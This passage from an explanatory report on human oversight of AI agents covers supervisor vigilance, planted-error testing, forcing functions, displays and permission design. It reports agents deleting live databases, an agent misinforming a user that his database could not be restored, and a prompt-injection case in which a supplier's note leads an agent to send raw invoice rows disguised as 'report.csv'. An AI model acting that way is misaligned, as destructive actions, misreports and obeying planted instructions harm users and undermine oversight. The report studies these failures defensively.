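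Reading a sample of the decisions would help to tell the two supervisors apart. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, tells organisations to log each time a person overrides an AI decision, and why. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends asking for reasons when people agree, and auditing a sample of those agreements. But the sample has to be large. If the careless supervisor approved all 10 harmful requests, an auditor who recognised every harmful request they read would still need to read about 250 of the 970 approvals for a 95% chance of finding any.

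### Rising approval among 400 code reviewers

Even several indicators together can leave more than one explanation open. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public projects. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines became about a fifth less frequent as reviewers gained experience. The median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes time in the queue, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

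Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approval rates: reviewers had learned that the agents deserved more trust, were approving more because their workload was growing, or were approving out of habit. They favour habit, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But reviewers also comment less when they find fewer problems, so better code would produce the same pattern.

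Two of their other checks are also less conclusive than they seem. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell while approval of agents' code rose, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. That pattern could reflect habit, but it could also reflect improvement in the agents. The rise also followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, but the two increase together for any one reviewer, so their effects are hard to separate. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved, and without one the data can't show whether habit or better code explains the rise.

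### Are experienced Claude Code users complacent?

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy is harder to interpret because one indicator suggests less supervision and another suggests more. Experienced users used full auto-approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. But they also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns (single stretches of the agent's work) compared with 5%.

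People who have seen hundreds of harmless actions may become complacent and stop checking. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who gave their agents more autonomy also said they more often approved actions without close review. Experienced users interrupt their agents more often, but the extra interruptions may have little to do with safety. Only about a third of all interruptions supplied missing context or corrections. If the same share holds for experienced users, they interrupted to correct or inform the agent in only about 3% of turns.

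Alternatively, experienced users may have found a better strategy. Approving each command takes attention away from the work as a whole, and someone who watches the whole may notice that the agent has misunderstood the task. Anthropic favours this reading, and adds that manual approval was the default at the time, so some users may have changed a setting that never suited them. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic therefore treats a rise in interventions as a good sign in one group and a fall as a good sign in another. It may be right about both, but if so, the direction of the change is not enough to show whether supervision has improved.

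*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that some users knowingly accept the risk to avoid permission prompts. These users may be neither complacent nor strategic.

Part of the rise in interruptions may come from the switch to auto-approval itself. A user who approves each action can object by refusing a prompt, while a user on auto-approval has to interrupt. If people at every level of experience interrupted 1% of turns when approving manually and 21% on auto-approval, and all sessions had the same number of turns, then raising the share of auto-approved sessions from 20% to 40% would raise the overall interruption rate from 5% to 9%. This is the increase Anthropic found, and it would not require anyone to become more watchful. A rate of 21% looks high beside the 4.5% in SWE-chat, so this probably explains only some of the increase.

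To tell whether users are becoming complacent or have found a better strategy, researchers would need to track the share of harmful actions that the same users stop before any damage as they gain experience. That share should fall as users turn on auto-approval if they are becoming complacent, and hold steady or rise if they have found a better strategy. The comparison would have to use tasks of similar difficulty, because experienced users may attempt harder ones. It would also help to know whether people use auto-approval on disposable copies or live databases, and how soon after an error they interrupt. Anthropic's study contains no such record of errors.

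SWE-chat offers slightly better evidence because it also measures code quality. When the agent wrote nearly all the code, developers kept 65% of its lines, compared with 56% when they shared the writing. Yet a security scanner flagged about three times as many new vulnerabilities per line in the code the agent wrote alone. Baumann and colleagues caution that higher acceptance could mean better-targeted work or less scrutiny. The scanner results suggest less scrutiny, although developers may also delegate different kinds of projects.

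### How airports test baggage screeners

Planting errors avoids much of this guesswork, because whoever plants an error knows the right answer. Airports do this with threat image projection. Software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, typically in 1% to 4% of bags. When the screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was projected. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. The system records every hit and miss.

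Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million projected threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners with better projection scores also did better in the covert tests, with almost 50% higher odds of passing for each standard deviation in score. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the projected ones. The scores are therefore better for comparing screeners or months than for estimating how many real items get through.

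Projection can also reveal changes in detection within a shift that an approval rate cannot. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on aviation security, describes a study in which detection of projected items fell by 2% after ten minutes of heavy work and then declined faster.

However, planting errors changes the detection rate it is meant to measure, because people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. Airports project fake threats onto X-ray images partly to counter this prevalence effect. Real bombs are extremely rare, but at the airport Buser and colleagues studied, 2.9% of bags had a projected threat, so screeners saw an apparent threat about once in every 34 bags. Similarly, if 0.3% of an agent's actions are harmful and the company plants errors in another 2%, the supervisor sees an apparent error rate of 2.3%, nearly eight times the real one. The resulting score applies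 to supervision with planted errors, and detection may be worse once the planting stops.

The airport's system also had no usable record of false alarms, so Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the screeners' performance reflected their ability to recognize threats (sensitivity) and how much reflected their readiness to report them (the criterion). For the same reason, a company that plants errors in an agent's work should also count the harmless actions its supervisors refuse.

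Planting errors in an agent's work requires some care. A fake command in an approval prompt, as in the experiment with 1,053 testers, is harmless, but a defect planted in code is riskier because someone has to remove it before release if the reviewer misses it.

### How many planted errors are enough?

Suppose a supervisor catches 17 of 20 planted errors. The detection rate is 85%, but 20 is a small sample. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result:

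[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is 0.85, *n* is 20, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is about 0.79 ± 0.15, or 64% to 95%, so the supervisor may be missing anywhere from one error in twenty to more than one in three.

If a supervisor catches 17 of 20 planted errors one month and 13 of 20 the next, the drop is only weak evidence that their vigilance has declined. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 27% of the time even if nothing had changed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in the catch rate from 85% to 65%, the company would need to plant about 73 errors each month. If it planted them in 2% of actions, the supervisor would have to review about 3,650 actions a month, which would take about 61 hours at a minute each.

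The airport data lead to a similar conclusion. In the earlier years, each screener had to see about 100 projections before the scores roughly separated stronger performers from weaker ones. By the end, each had to see 189, because most screeners had become so good at spotting the projections that their scores were bunched near the top. Buser and colleagues recommend a stricter standard, which requires more projections, when a score has consequences for the screener.

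Pooling results across a team gives a useful estimate of the detection rate sooner than testing one supervisor alone. If 20 supervisors each face 10 planted errors and together catch 170 of the 200, the 95% confidence interval for the team's detection rate is roughly 79% to 89%. This estimate describes how the team did on those errors but is of little use for judging any one member.

### Objections to testing and monitoring supervisors

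**Planted errors may be unlike real ones.** Fake threats projected into X-ray images of baggage sometimes look artificial, for example when a bomb lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed such images to 83 professional screeners. Poor alignment made the items easier to spot but affected only about one image in six. The researchers estimate that without poor alignment, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

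The problem could be much worse with agents, because it is easier to plant a command that deletes a database than to invent a believable misreading of a billing rule. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes measuring the mismatch by dividing the share of the agent's own errors that a reviewer misses by the share of independently planted errors they miss. If supervisors miss 15% of planted errors but a later audit finds that they missed 45% of the agent's own, the ratio is 3 and the planted errors are much too easy to catch. The true ratio may be higher, since the audit will also miss some of the agent's errors.

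Even realistic tests may overstate how well people supervise, because people may be more alert in a test than in ordinary work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that controlled experiments in which an AI system tries to sabotage research measure how much sabotage an organisation could detect, which may be more than it detects in practice.

Supervisors may also learn to recognise the tests. The airport replaced at least 10% of its projected images each year, yet detection rates rose over the four years. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had become better at finding weapons or more familiar with the images. A screener who learns from the feedback that a suspicious item is not a projection may also wrongly assume that the bag is safe, particularly if every threat they have ever met was a projection. Covert tests with real items help prevent this.

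**Measures become targets.** If a company rewards supervisors for catching planted errors, the easiest way to improve is to object more often. The earlier supervisor, who stopped 8 of 10 harmful actions and 50 of 990 harmless ones, could raise their detection rate from 80% to 95% by lowering their criterion, without becoming more sensitive, but they would then stop about 200 harmless actions. A minimum review time is even easier to satisfy, since a supervisor can leave the window open without reviewing anything. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate is not necessarily a sign of good oversight and recommends reviewing individual cases as well.

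Monitoring supervisors is a form of workplace surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues concede this about their own proposals and warn that employers could reuse the data to evaluate performance. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners for their projection scores, and EU rules require extra training for those who score below a threshold. A log of every file a developer opened and every pause they took would be more intrusive than a score, and could make an overloaded person look negligent.

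This is a good reason to report results for teams instead of individuals, as are the small samples. Measuring nothing is harder to justify, because an employer with no measurements may discover the problem only after a disaster and then blame whoever was on duty.

### Recovery drills

A planted error tests whether a supervisor objects, but not whether the objection has any effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes how a review step can record a rejection without stopping the action. A company with this fault could lose its database even if its supervisors caught every planted error.

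In a recovery drill, staff stage a failure in a copy of the system for the supervisor to handle. For example, an agent might launch a script that keeps deleting test records after its window closes. The organisers time the deletions and the restoration, and compare the supervisor's account of the damage with the actual damage. In the earlier condition *n* + *u* + *d* + *a* < *T*, planted errors help estimate *n*, the time taken to notice. A drill measures the time taken to understand (*u*), decide (*d*) and act (*a*), and shows whether *T* is as long as the company believes.

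The drill should continue after the database is restored. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring the effects that remain after a restoration and what they cost, so the staged failure could include a payment or a batch of customer emails, sent to test accounts.

Recent incidents suggest what else to test. Summer Yue could have learned beforehand that she had no way to stop her agent from her phone. If PocketOS had tried to restore its data without the volume that held its live database, it would have discovered that its newest remaining backup was months old. A practice rollback would have shown Jason Lemkin that Replit could restore his database, despite what the agent told him.

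Drills are an imperfect test of supervision. Supervisors who know a drill is coming are already at their desks and paying attention, so an announced drill measures something close to their best response time. An unannounced drill is more realistic, but a supervisor who mistakes it for a real emergency may shut down live systems. Drills also cover only the kinds of failure their organisers thought of.

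A failed drill is more informative than a successful one. One failure proves that a stop control or backup doesn't work under the conditions tested. Three successes in a row are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a procedure that fails 63% of the time. Successful drills also apply only to the setup that the staff tested, so a company needs to repeat the drill when its agent gains access to another system.

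## Keeping supervisors attentive

A company whose supervisors miss too many planted errors can try to make them more attentive. Urging people to concentrate failed in Mackworth's experiments, so most proposals change the work itself. The table lists the main proposals, of which only the last has been tested directly with an AI agent.

| Measure | Failure it targets | What tests found | Tested with AI agents? |
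|---|---|---|---|
| Recording one's own view before seeing the AI's | Automation bias | A gain in choosing meals, none in judging heart sounds | No |
| Answering questions about an AI's plan | Automation bias | No clear gain over having no questions | Partly, with plans for writing tasks |
| Taking the task back for a short time | Complacency | Better detection afterwards in a flight simulation | No |
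| Experiencing failures in training | Complacency | Fewer missed faults, but no fewer wrong recommendations followed | No |
| Breaks and rotation | Vigilance failure | Breaks helped in the laboratory | No |
| Practice without AI | Skill loss | Indirect evidence only | No |
| A clearer display of the agent's work | Missed errors in finished work | Faster review, but no more errors found | Yes, with 12 people |

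### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes a person think at the moment of decision, when they might otherwise accept a suggestion out of habit. In one version, people record their own answer before they see the AI's. If they saw the AI's answer first, they might only look for reasons to agree with it. Having already answered, they will notice any disagreement and have a reason to look again.

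*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, and a quarter of them were wrong because it had overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. In the forcing designs, participants answered before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or worked without AI.

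| Choosing the ingredient to remove | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Answered correctly when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Answered correctly over all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but people without AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that people did slightly worse with forcing when the AI was right. Based on the averages, they answered about 67% of those questions correctly, compared with 72% when the suggestion appeared immediately. That difference may be due to chance, but it would matter a great deal with a reliable agent. If the same changes applied to 1,000 actions of which 10 were wrong, people would judge about two more of the wrong actions correctly but misjudge about 50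 more of the others. That would be worthwhile for commands that could destroy a database, but not for routine edits.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the evidence that people dislike forcing is weaker than this suggests. Participants found the forcing designs significantly more complex, but they were only slightly less willing to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78 out of 5), a difference that was not significant. The rest of the evidence is a correlation, in which people who did better when the AI's suggestions were wrong liked and trusted the system less. People who notice an AI's mistakes have good reason to trust it less, whatever the design.

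The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is what helped.

### Why answering first did not help with heart sounds

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested in isolation the effect of answering before seeing the AI's recommendation. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the recommendation before listening, and half answered first and could revise their answer after seeing it.

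The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, then lowered its accuracy from 90% over the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally zero. Participants' final answers fell from 81% correct in the first block to 58% in the last. In that block, people who gave an initial answer before seeing the AI's recommendation got 52% right, while those who saw the recommendation first got 65%.

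The gap in the last block is not strong evidence that answering first does harm. The effect of answering first varied significantly across the four blocks, but a simple test on the last block's averages gives *p* ≈ 0.09. The researchers also paired the sounds in that block with images from other recordings, as a further sign of malfunction, so the AI's errors were not the only change. The trial does show that answering first did not protect people when the AI malfunctioned.

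The participants' final answers became significantly less accurate as the AI got worse, but their first answers did not, so they must have been replacing correct answers with the AI's wrong ones. Their confidence in their first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and when the researchers asked directly, only 18 said they had noticed.

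Answering first can therefore help a person form an independent view but give them no reason to keep it. That may explain why the two experiments disagree. Someone who can see rice on a plate has firm evidence that an AI has overlooked it, while someone who thinks they heard a faint murmur may doubt their own ears. If so, a code reviewer would gain little from guessing whether a change is correct before opening it. Listing the cases the code must handle, such as refunds, and then testing them might help more, because a failed test is hard to dismiss. Nobody seems to have tried this with agents.

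### Asking questions about a plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, studied a task closer to agent supervision. They gave 214 people an AI's step-by-step plan and draft for each of five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained an error, such as a missing step. Before giving a final judgment, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step. A second group had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

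People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and people who answered the what-if question accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was the only significant one in overreliance, so neither question was clearly better than no question. Asking both did not help more than asking about assumptions alone. Participants still rated the what-if question as more helpful, so a company that chose prompts based on user preference could choose the wrong one.

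Even the advantage of looking for assumptions is uncertain. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, participants asked to look for assumptions had lower odds of judging the work accurately than those asked no question. Their group was also the smallest, with 45 people compared with 60 in the no-question group, because some participants left before finishing. If the least patient people left, those who remained would look more careful than the full group. But 59 people finished in the group asked both questions, so extra effort alone probably didn't drive people away.

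### Taking the task back for ten minutes

Temporary manual control is a remedy for complacency. Supervisors who have stopped checking an automated task have to do the task themselves for a while, which brings their attention back to it.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether people monitor automation better after briefly doing its task themselves. They used a flight simulation much like the 1993 one, in which an automated routine monitored the engine gauges. In the first 40 minutes of the 90-minute experiment, every group detected few of the routine's failures. One group then took over the gauges for ten minutes. In a second group, only the people who had been monitoring poorly did so. For the comparison groups, the gauges stayed automated throughout. After the automation resumed, both groups that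 had been given manual control detected significantly more failures than before.

The result shows that poor monitoring can be reversed within a session. It doesn't show that manual work was the cause, because no group had a different kind of interruption, and in Mackworth's experiments a telephone call was enough to improve monitoring. The experiment also followed people for only 40 minutes after they handed the gauges back to the automation, so the benefit could fade after that.

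A developer might do the equivalent by moving one batch of payment records by hand while the agent waits. But the task with the gauges stayed the same throughout, whereas an agent may go on to something quite different. Ten minutes of manual work in every 90 would also use 11% of the supervisor's time, and someone running several agents would have to leave the others unattended.

### Training people with failures

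Seeing an agent make a mistake may affect supervisors more than a warning that it makes them. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared the two with 24 participants, who ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. In training, one group experienced faults for which the aid raised no alarm, while the other group only heard that such failures might occur.

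People who had experienced missed alarms checked the process more and overlooked fewer faults that the aid hadn't announced (omission errors). But their distrust of the alarms didn't extend to the aid's diagnoses. They were no better at checking those, and they followed wrong recommendations (commission errors) just as often.

This helps to reconcile the result with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, in which Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. People who practice with a system that works have no reason to check it. Seeing it fail gives them a reason, but perhaps only to check for that kind of failure. A developer who watched an agent delete files during a training session may afterwards read every deletion command but still accept an incorrect billing rule.

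Training for agent supervisors would need to include several kinds of failure, such as a silent error and a false report of success. The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which programmers resolved more silent errors after learning which of their first programs were wrong, though practice may explain part of that gain.

### Breaks, rotation and practice without AI

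Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that divide long or high-stakes work among several people. They argue that these measures keep working even when a supervisor's judgment has worsened. This is an advantage over self-monitoring, which requires a tired person to notice that they are tired. The advantage holds only if the organisation sets the schedule, because a developer who chooses when to rest may put off resting until the agent finishes.

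The evidence for breaks comes mainly from laboratory tasks with brief signals, and the research on mammogram readers didn't show that they found more cancers after a break. A break also leaves the agent running unsupervised unless it pauses or someone else takes over.

Rotation brings in a fresh supervisor who doesn't know what the agent has done. If shifts last an hour and each newcomer needs 15 minutes to catch up, the supervisor on duty is still catching up for a quarter of the time. Overlapping shifts would prevent this but take more staff time. A written handover takes less, but if the agent writes it, the newcomer starts with the agent's own account of its work.

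Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that people regularly do the task themselves, without AI. This protects skill more than attention. Even for maintaining skill, it may not be enough, since the detection rate in the colonoscopy study fell even though the doctors still did hundreds of examinations without AI. Practice might have to include feedback on what the person missed, which ordinary work rarely provides.

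### Can a clearer display help people find errors?

The best direct evidence about agents comes from three small studies at Microsoft, each with 12 employees. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) examined how people check an agent that browses the web. The agent's normal display shows its plan, actions, summaries and screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one, and only three participants noticed. This information was in the record, but participants found the record long and repetitive.

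The researchers then compared three shorter displays of finished work:

- a **flowchart** of the agent's main actions;
- a **cited summary**, with links from its statements to screenshots;
- a **specification**, which listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed.

| Display | Wrong answers judged acceptably | Right answers judged acceptably | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
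| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a good judgment. The specification produced the best results but took the longest to use, partly because people had to return to the full record to understand how the agent had worked. Each display came with different tasks, so easier tasks may explain some of the specification's advantage.

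In the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full record, so that clicking a requirement led to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong.

| Result | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| All answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
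| Time when people correctly rejected a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The new display's small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people rejected with the ordinary display. The new display helped people find errors about 40 seconds sooner, but they were more confident when they missed one.

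The study had too few participants to rule out either a useful gain or a loss in accuracy. The estimate for confidence is also imprecise because it is based on 11 missed errors with each display. Participants could search the web freely, and many repeated the agent's task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. They might not repeat the task in ordinary work.

### Why a clear account can raise false confidence

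A clear account of the agent's work makes some errors easier to find. If the display lists "assumed child's ticket price" among the agent's assumptions, the reviewer doesn't have to find it in a long record. But the list can also make reviewers less likely to suspect errors it omits. They may see sensible steps and supporting screenshots without realising that the agent never opened a better source. One participant said they could check certain facts but not whether the agent's search was complete.

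In the second study, people who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A reasonable plan is only weak evidence of a correct result, because the agent can carry out any step badly. People caught the fewest errors with the flowchart, which showed the overall process most prominently.

The new display also put a green tick beside each requirement the agent had apparently met. The researchers added these ticks by hand, following the agent's own account even where it was mistaken. The ticks therefore looked like the result of a check but partly repeated the agent's claims.

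Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 30% chance that an answer is wrong. Right answers get a full set of ticks 95% of the time, and wrong answers get one 60% of the time. After seeing a full set, the reviewer should put the chance of an error at

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 21%

If the reviewer believes only 10% of wrong answers would get a full set of ticks, the same calculation gives about 4%. The ticks are useful evidence in both cases, but a reviewer who assumes 10% greatly overestimates their value. Reviewers could place more confidence in ticks from a check that doesn't rely on the agent's account, and in a display that marked which requirements nobody had verified.

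### Slower work, routine answers and disabled prompts

Most of these measures take time, and they take more as the number of actions grows. A supervisor who must wait 30 seconds before deciding on each of 240 actions an hour would spend two hours waiting for every hour of the agents' work. If the delay applied only to the ten riskiest actions in a thousand, the waiting would total five minutes.

Repeated friction can also become routine. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a forcing function may improve average results in an experiment while teaching experienced reviewers to type meaningless text. For example, a developer might write a thoughtful reason for the first approval of the week but only "looks fine" for the two-hundredth. The forcing experiments were too short to test this, since participants took about 15 minutes on average in Buçinca and colleagues' study and about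 an hour in Ghosh and colleagues' study.

Some supervisors will turn off a measure meant to keep them attentive. Suppose a prompt raises the share of dangerous commands that supervisors stop from 40% to 50%, but some users respond by bypassing approvals, so they stop none. The gain disappears once a fifth of users do this, assuming everyone faces equally many dangerous commands. Many Claude Code sessions already run without permission checks, though for various reasons. An employer can lock the setting, but users can still give the prompt a meaningless answer.

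## Reducing what supervisors must check

Delays and required explanations take more of the supervisor's attention each time they apply. Because that attention is limited, a company can instead reduce what the supervisor must check. It can forbid some actions, confine the agent to an environment where its mistakes do little damage, and review small changes in batches. It can then require individual approval only for actions with serious consequences.

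### Sorting one day's actions by stakes and reversibility

Suppose a coding agent takes 400 actions in a day while working on a company's billing software. The company sorts the actions by how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone could undo it.

| Action | Number | Stakes | Can the company undo it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and searching project files | 230 | Low | Nothing to undo | Allow |
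| Editing a separate copy of the code | 110 | Low until release | Yes | Review together before release |
| Running tests on invented customers | 44 | Low | Yes | Allow in an isolated environment |
| Commenting on colleagues' tickets | 8 | Low | Not fully | Allow up to a daily limit |
| Archiving old customer accounts | 5 | High | Yes, for 48 hours | Allow, then review the same day |
| Emailing customers | 2 | High | No | Approve each one |
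| Deleting a live storage volume | 1 | High | No | Forbid |

Approving all 400 actions at a minute each would take 6 hours 40 minutes. If the actions are sorted first, the supervisor might spend 45 minutes on the code, 15 on the archived accounts and 10 on the emails.

An action's place in the table can change. A faulty edit does no harm until the company releases the code and starts overcharging customers, so the grouped review has to come before the release. An archived account is permanently lost after 48 hours. The sorting also fails if the company is wrong about what the agent can reach. For example, PocketOS's agent deleted the live database while working on a test version of the software.

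Some developers already sort their work this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses automatic checks for most work but verifies each step by hand when the agent touches live infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, reads the agent's code reviews before they go to colleagues. Anthropic published these accounts to promote its product, so they show the approach is practical but not how many errors it prevents.

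### Permissions, isolation and limits

A fixed permission is a rule that the software enforces whatever happens in the conversation. Jason Lemkin's code freeze existed only as an instruction to the agent, so no software enforced it. In Claude Code, an "allow" rule lets an action run, an "ask" rule makes the program prompt the user, and a "deny" rule blocks the action in every mode.

These rules can miss actions because they match the text of a command. Anthropic warns that an "ask" rule for commands beginning "git push", which upload code, will not catch an upload written another way. Withholding access is more reliable because an agent without credentials for the live database can't delete it, however it writes the command.

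**Isolated environments.** Isolation limits what an agent can affect, even when it acts without asking permission. An agent working in a disposable copy of a project can delete every file without harming the original. Anthropic describes this approach as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Isolation also doesn't prevent harm from errors in the finished work, such as a billing function that ignores refunds, once that work is used outside the environment.

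Limits on irreversible actions reduce damage even when nobody is watching. The agent that deleted five records a second removed 375 before its supervisor could stop it. If the database had allowed only 20 deletions an hour, the company would have lost at most 20 records in that time. The limit has to apply to total deletions, because an agent with only a per-command limit could delete 20 records with each of a hundred commands. The limit will also interrupt legitimate bulk work, and the supervisor then has to decide whether to lift it.

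### How often should an agent ask for confirmation?

Grouped review requires deciding how much work to put in each group. An agent that asks for review after every step keeps interrupting its user, but one that asks only at the end may base many later steps on an early mistake. In *When Should Users Check?*, a paper for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculated where to place the checks so that a task takes the least time.

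They first watched eight people supervise agents and found a common sequence. The user confirms whether the result looks right. If it doesn't, the user goes through the steps from the beginning to find the first error and tells the agent how to correct it, and the agent redoes the work from there. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. Leaving out the time to explain the correction, which doesn't affect where the checks should go, the expected time to finish is

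*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P* × *V*(*j*) + Σ *q*ₘ × [*D*ₘ + *R*ₘ + *V*(*m* − 1)]

*C* is the time to confirm the result, and *P* is the probability that all the steps since the last check are right. *V* is the shortest expected time to finish from a given step. *q*ₘ is the probability that the first error is at step *m*, *D*ₘ is the time to find it, and *R*ₘ is the time to redo the work from that step. The sum covers every step where the first error could be. The program works backwards from the last step and picks the best next check for each starting point.

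To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a task has 12 steps. Confirming a result takes 15 seconds, inspecting a step takes 2 seconds and redoing one takes 10 seconds. The table gives the time added to the agent's first run, assuming every repair works.

| First error | One check at the end | A check after every four steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Step 2 | 144 seconds | 94 seconds |
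| Step 7 | 104 seconds | 86 seconds |
| Step 12 | 64 seconds | 78 seconds |

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the schedule cut the average time from 265 seconds to 229 (13.5%), and 81% of participants preferred it. The time fell by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but rose by 4.5% when it came late.

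Every task in this comparison contained an error, which favoured the extra checks. At the error rates the researchers assumed, about a third of tasks would contain no errors, and a better agent would complete many more without error. In the example, if an error is possible only at step 2, checking every four steps saves 50 seconds when the error occurs and wastes 30 seconds when it doesn't. The extra checks therefore save time on average only if the chance of that error is above 37.5%.

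The model also assumes that users recognise any error when they check, though users in Zhou and colleagues' preliminary study missed an error in 5 of 40 tasks. It measures only time, so a deleted database counts as a loss of just the seconds needed to redo the steps. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include other losses and require a check before high-stakes actions. For now, the model is useful for grouping reversible work, such as the 110 code edits, but not for deciding whether someone should approve an email to customers.

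### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

Sorting actions one at a time can miss harm that comes from a combination of them, as when one agent copies customer records into a folder that another later publishes. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the totals to an outside auditor. Malicious instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file named "report.csv", which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user allows the agent to send files and has approved the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

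The proposed remedy is to ask the user to approve the consequence as well as the action. Software separate from the agent tracks which files were used to make each new file. The approval request shows the user's original restriction, the exact action, and a statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The user can open the records behind this statement, and the request leaves the user to judge whether the action is forbidden.

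Eighty volunteers, 20 for each of four interfaces, judged 12 requests each. Half of the requests broke the user's restrictions.

| What the request showed | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
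| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two interfaces contained the same facts, and the difference between their results was uncertain. Hossain and colleagues estimate that, after adjustment, the consequence statement reduced forbidden approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

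Sensitivity (*d′*), calculated with the signal detection formulas, rises from about 1.3 in the top row to 1.8 in the bottom row, so people could tell forbidden actions from permitted ones more easily. The criterion (*c*) falls from about 0.8 to 0.2, so they needed less evidence to refuse. These estimates are rough because they pool different people's decisions.

People took twice as long to judge the consequence statement as the short description, which is a reason to reserve it for serious actions. The statement also didn't help with violations that passed through several intermediate steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these whether they saw the log or the statement.

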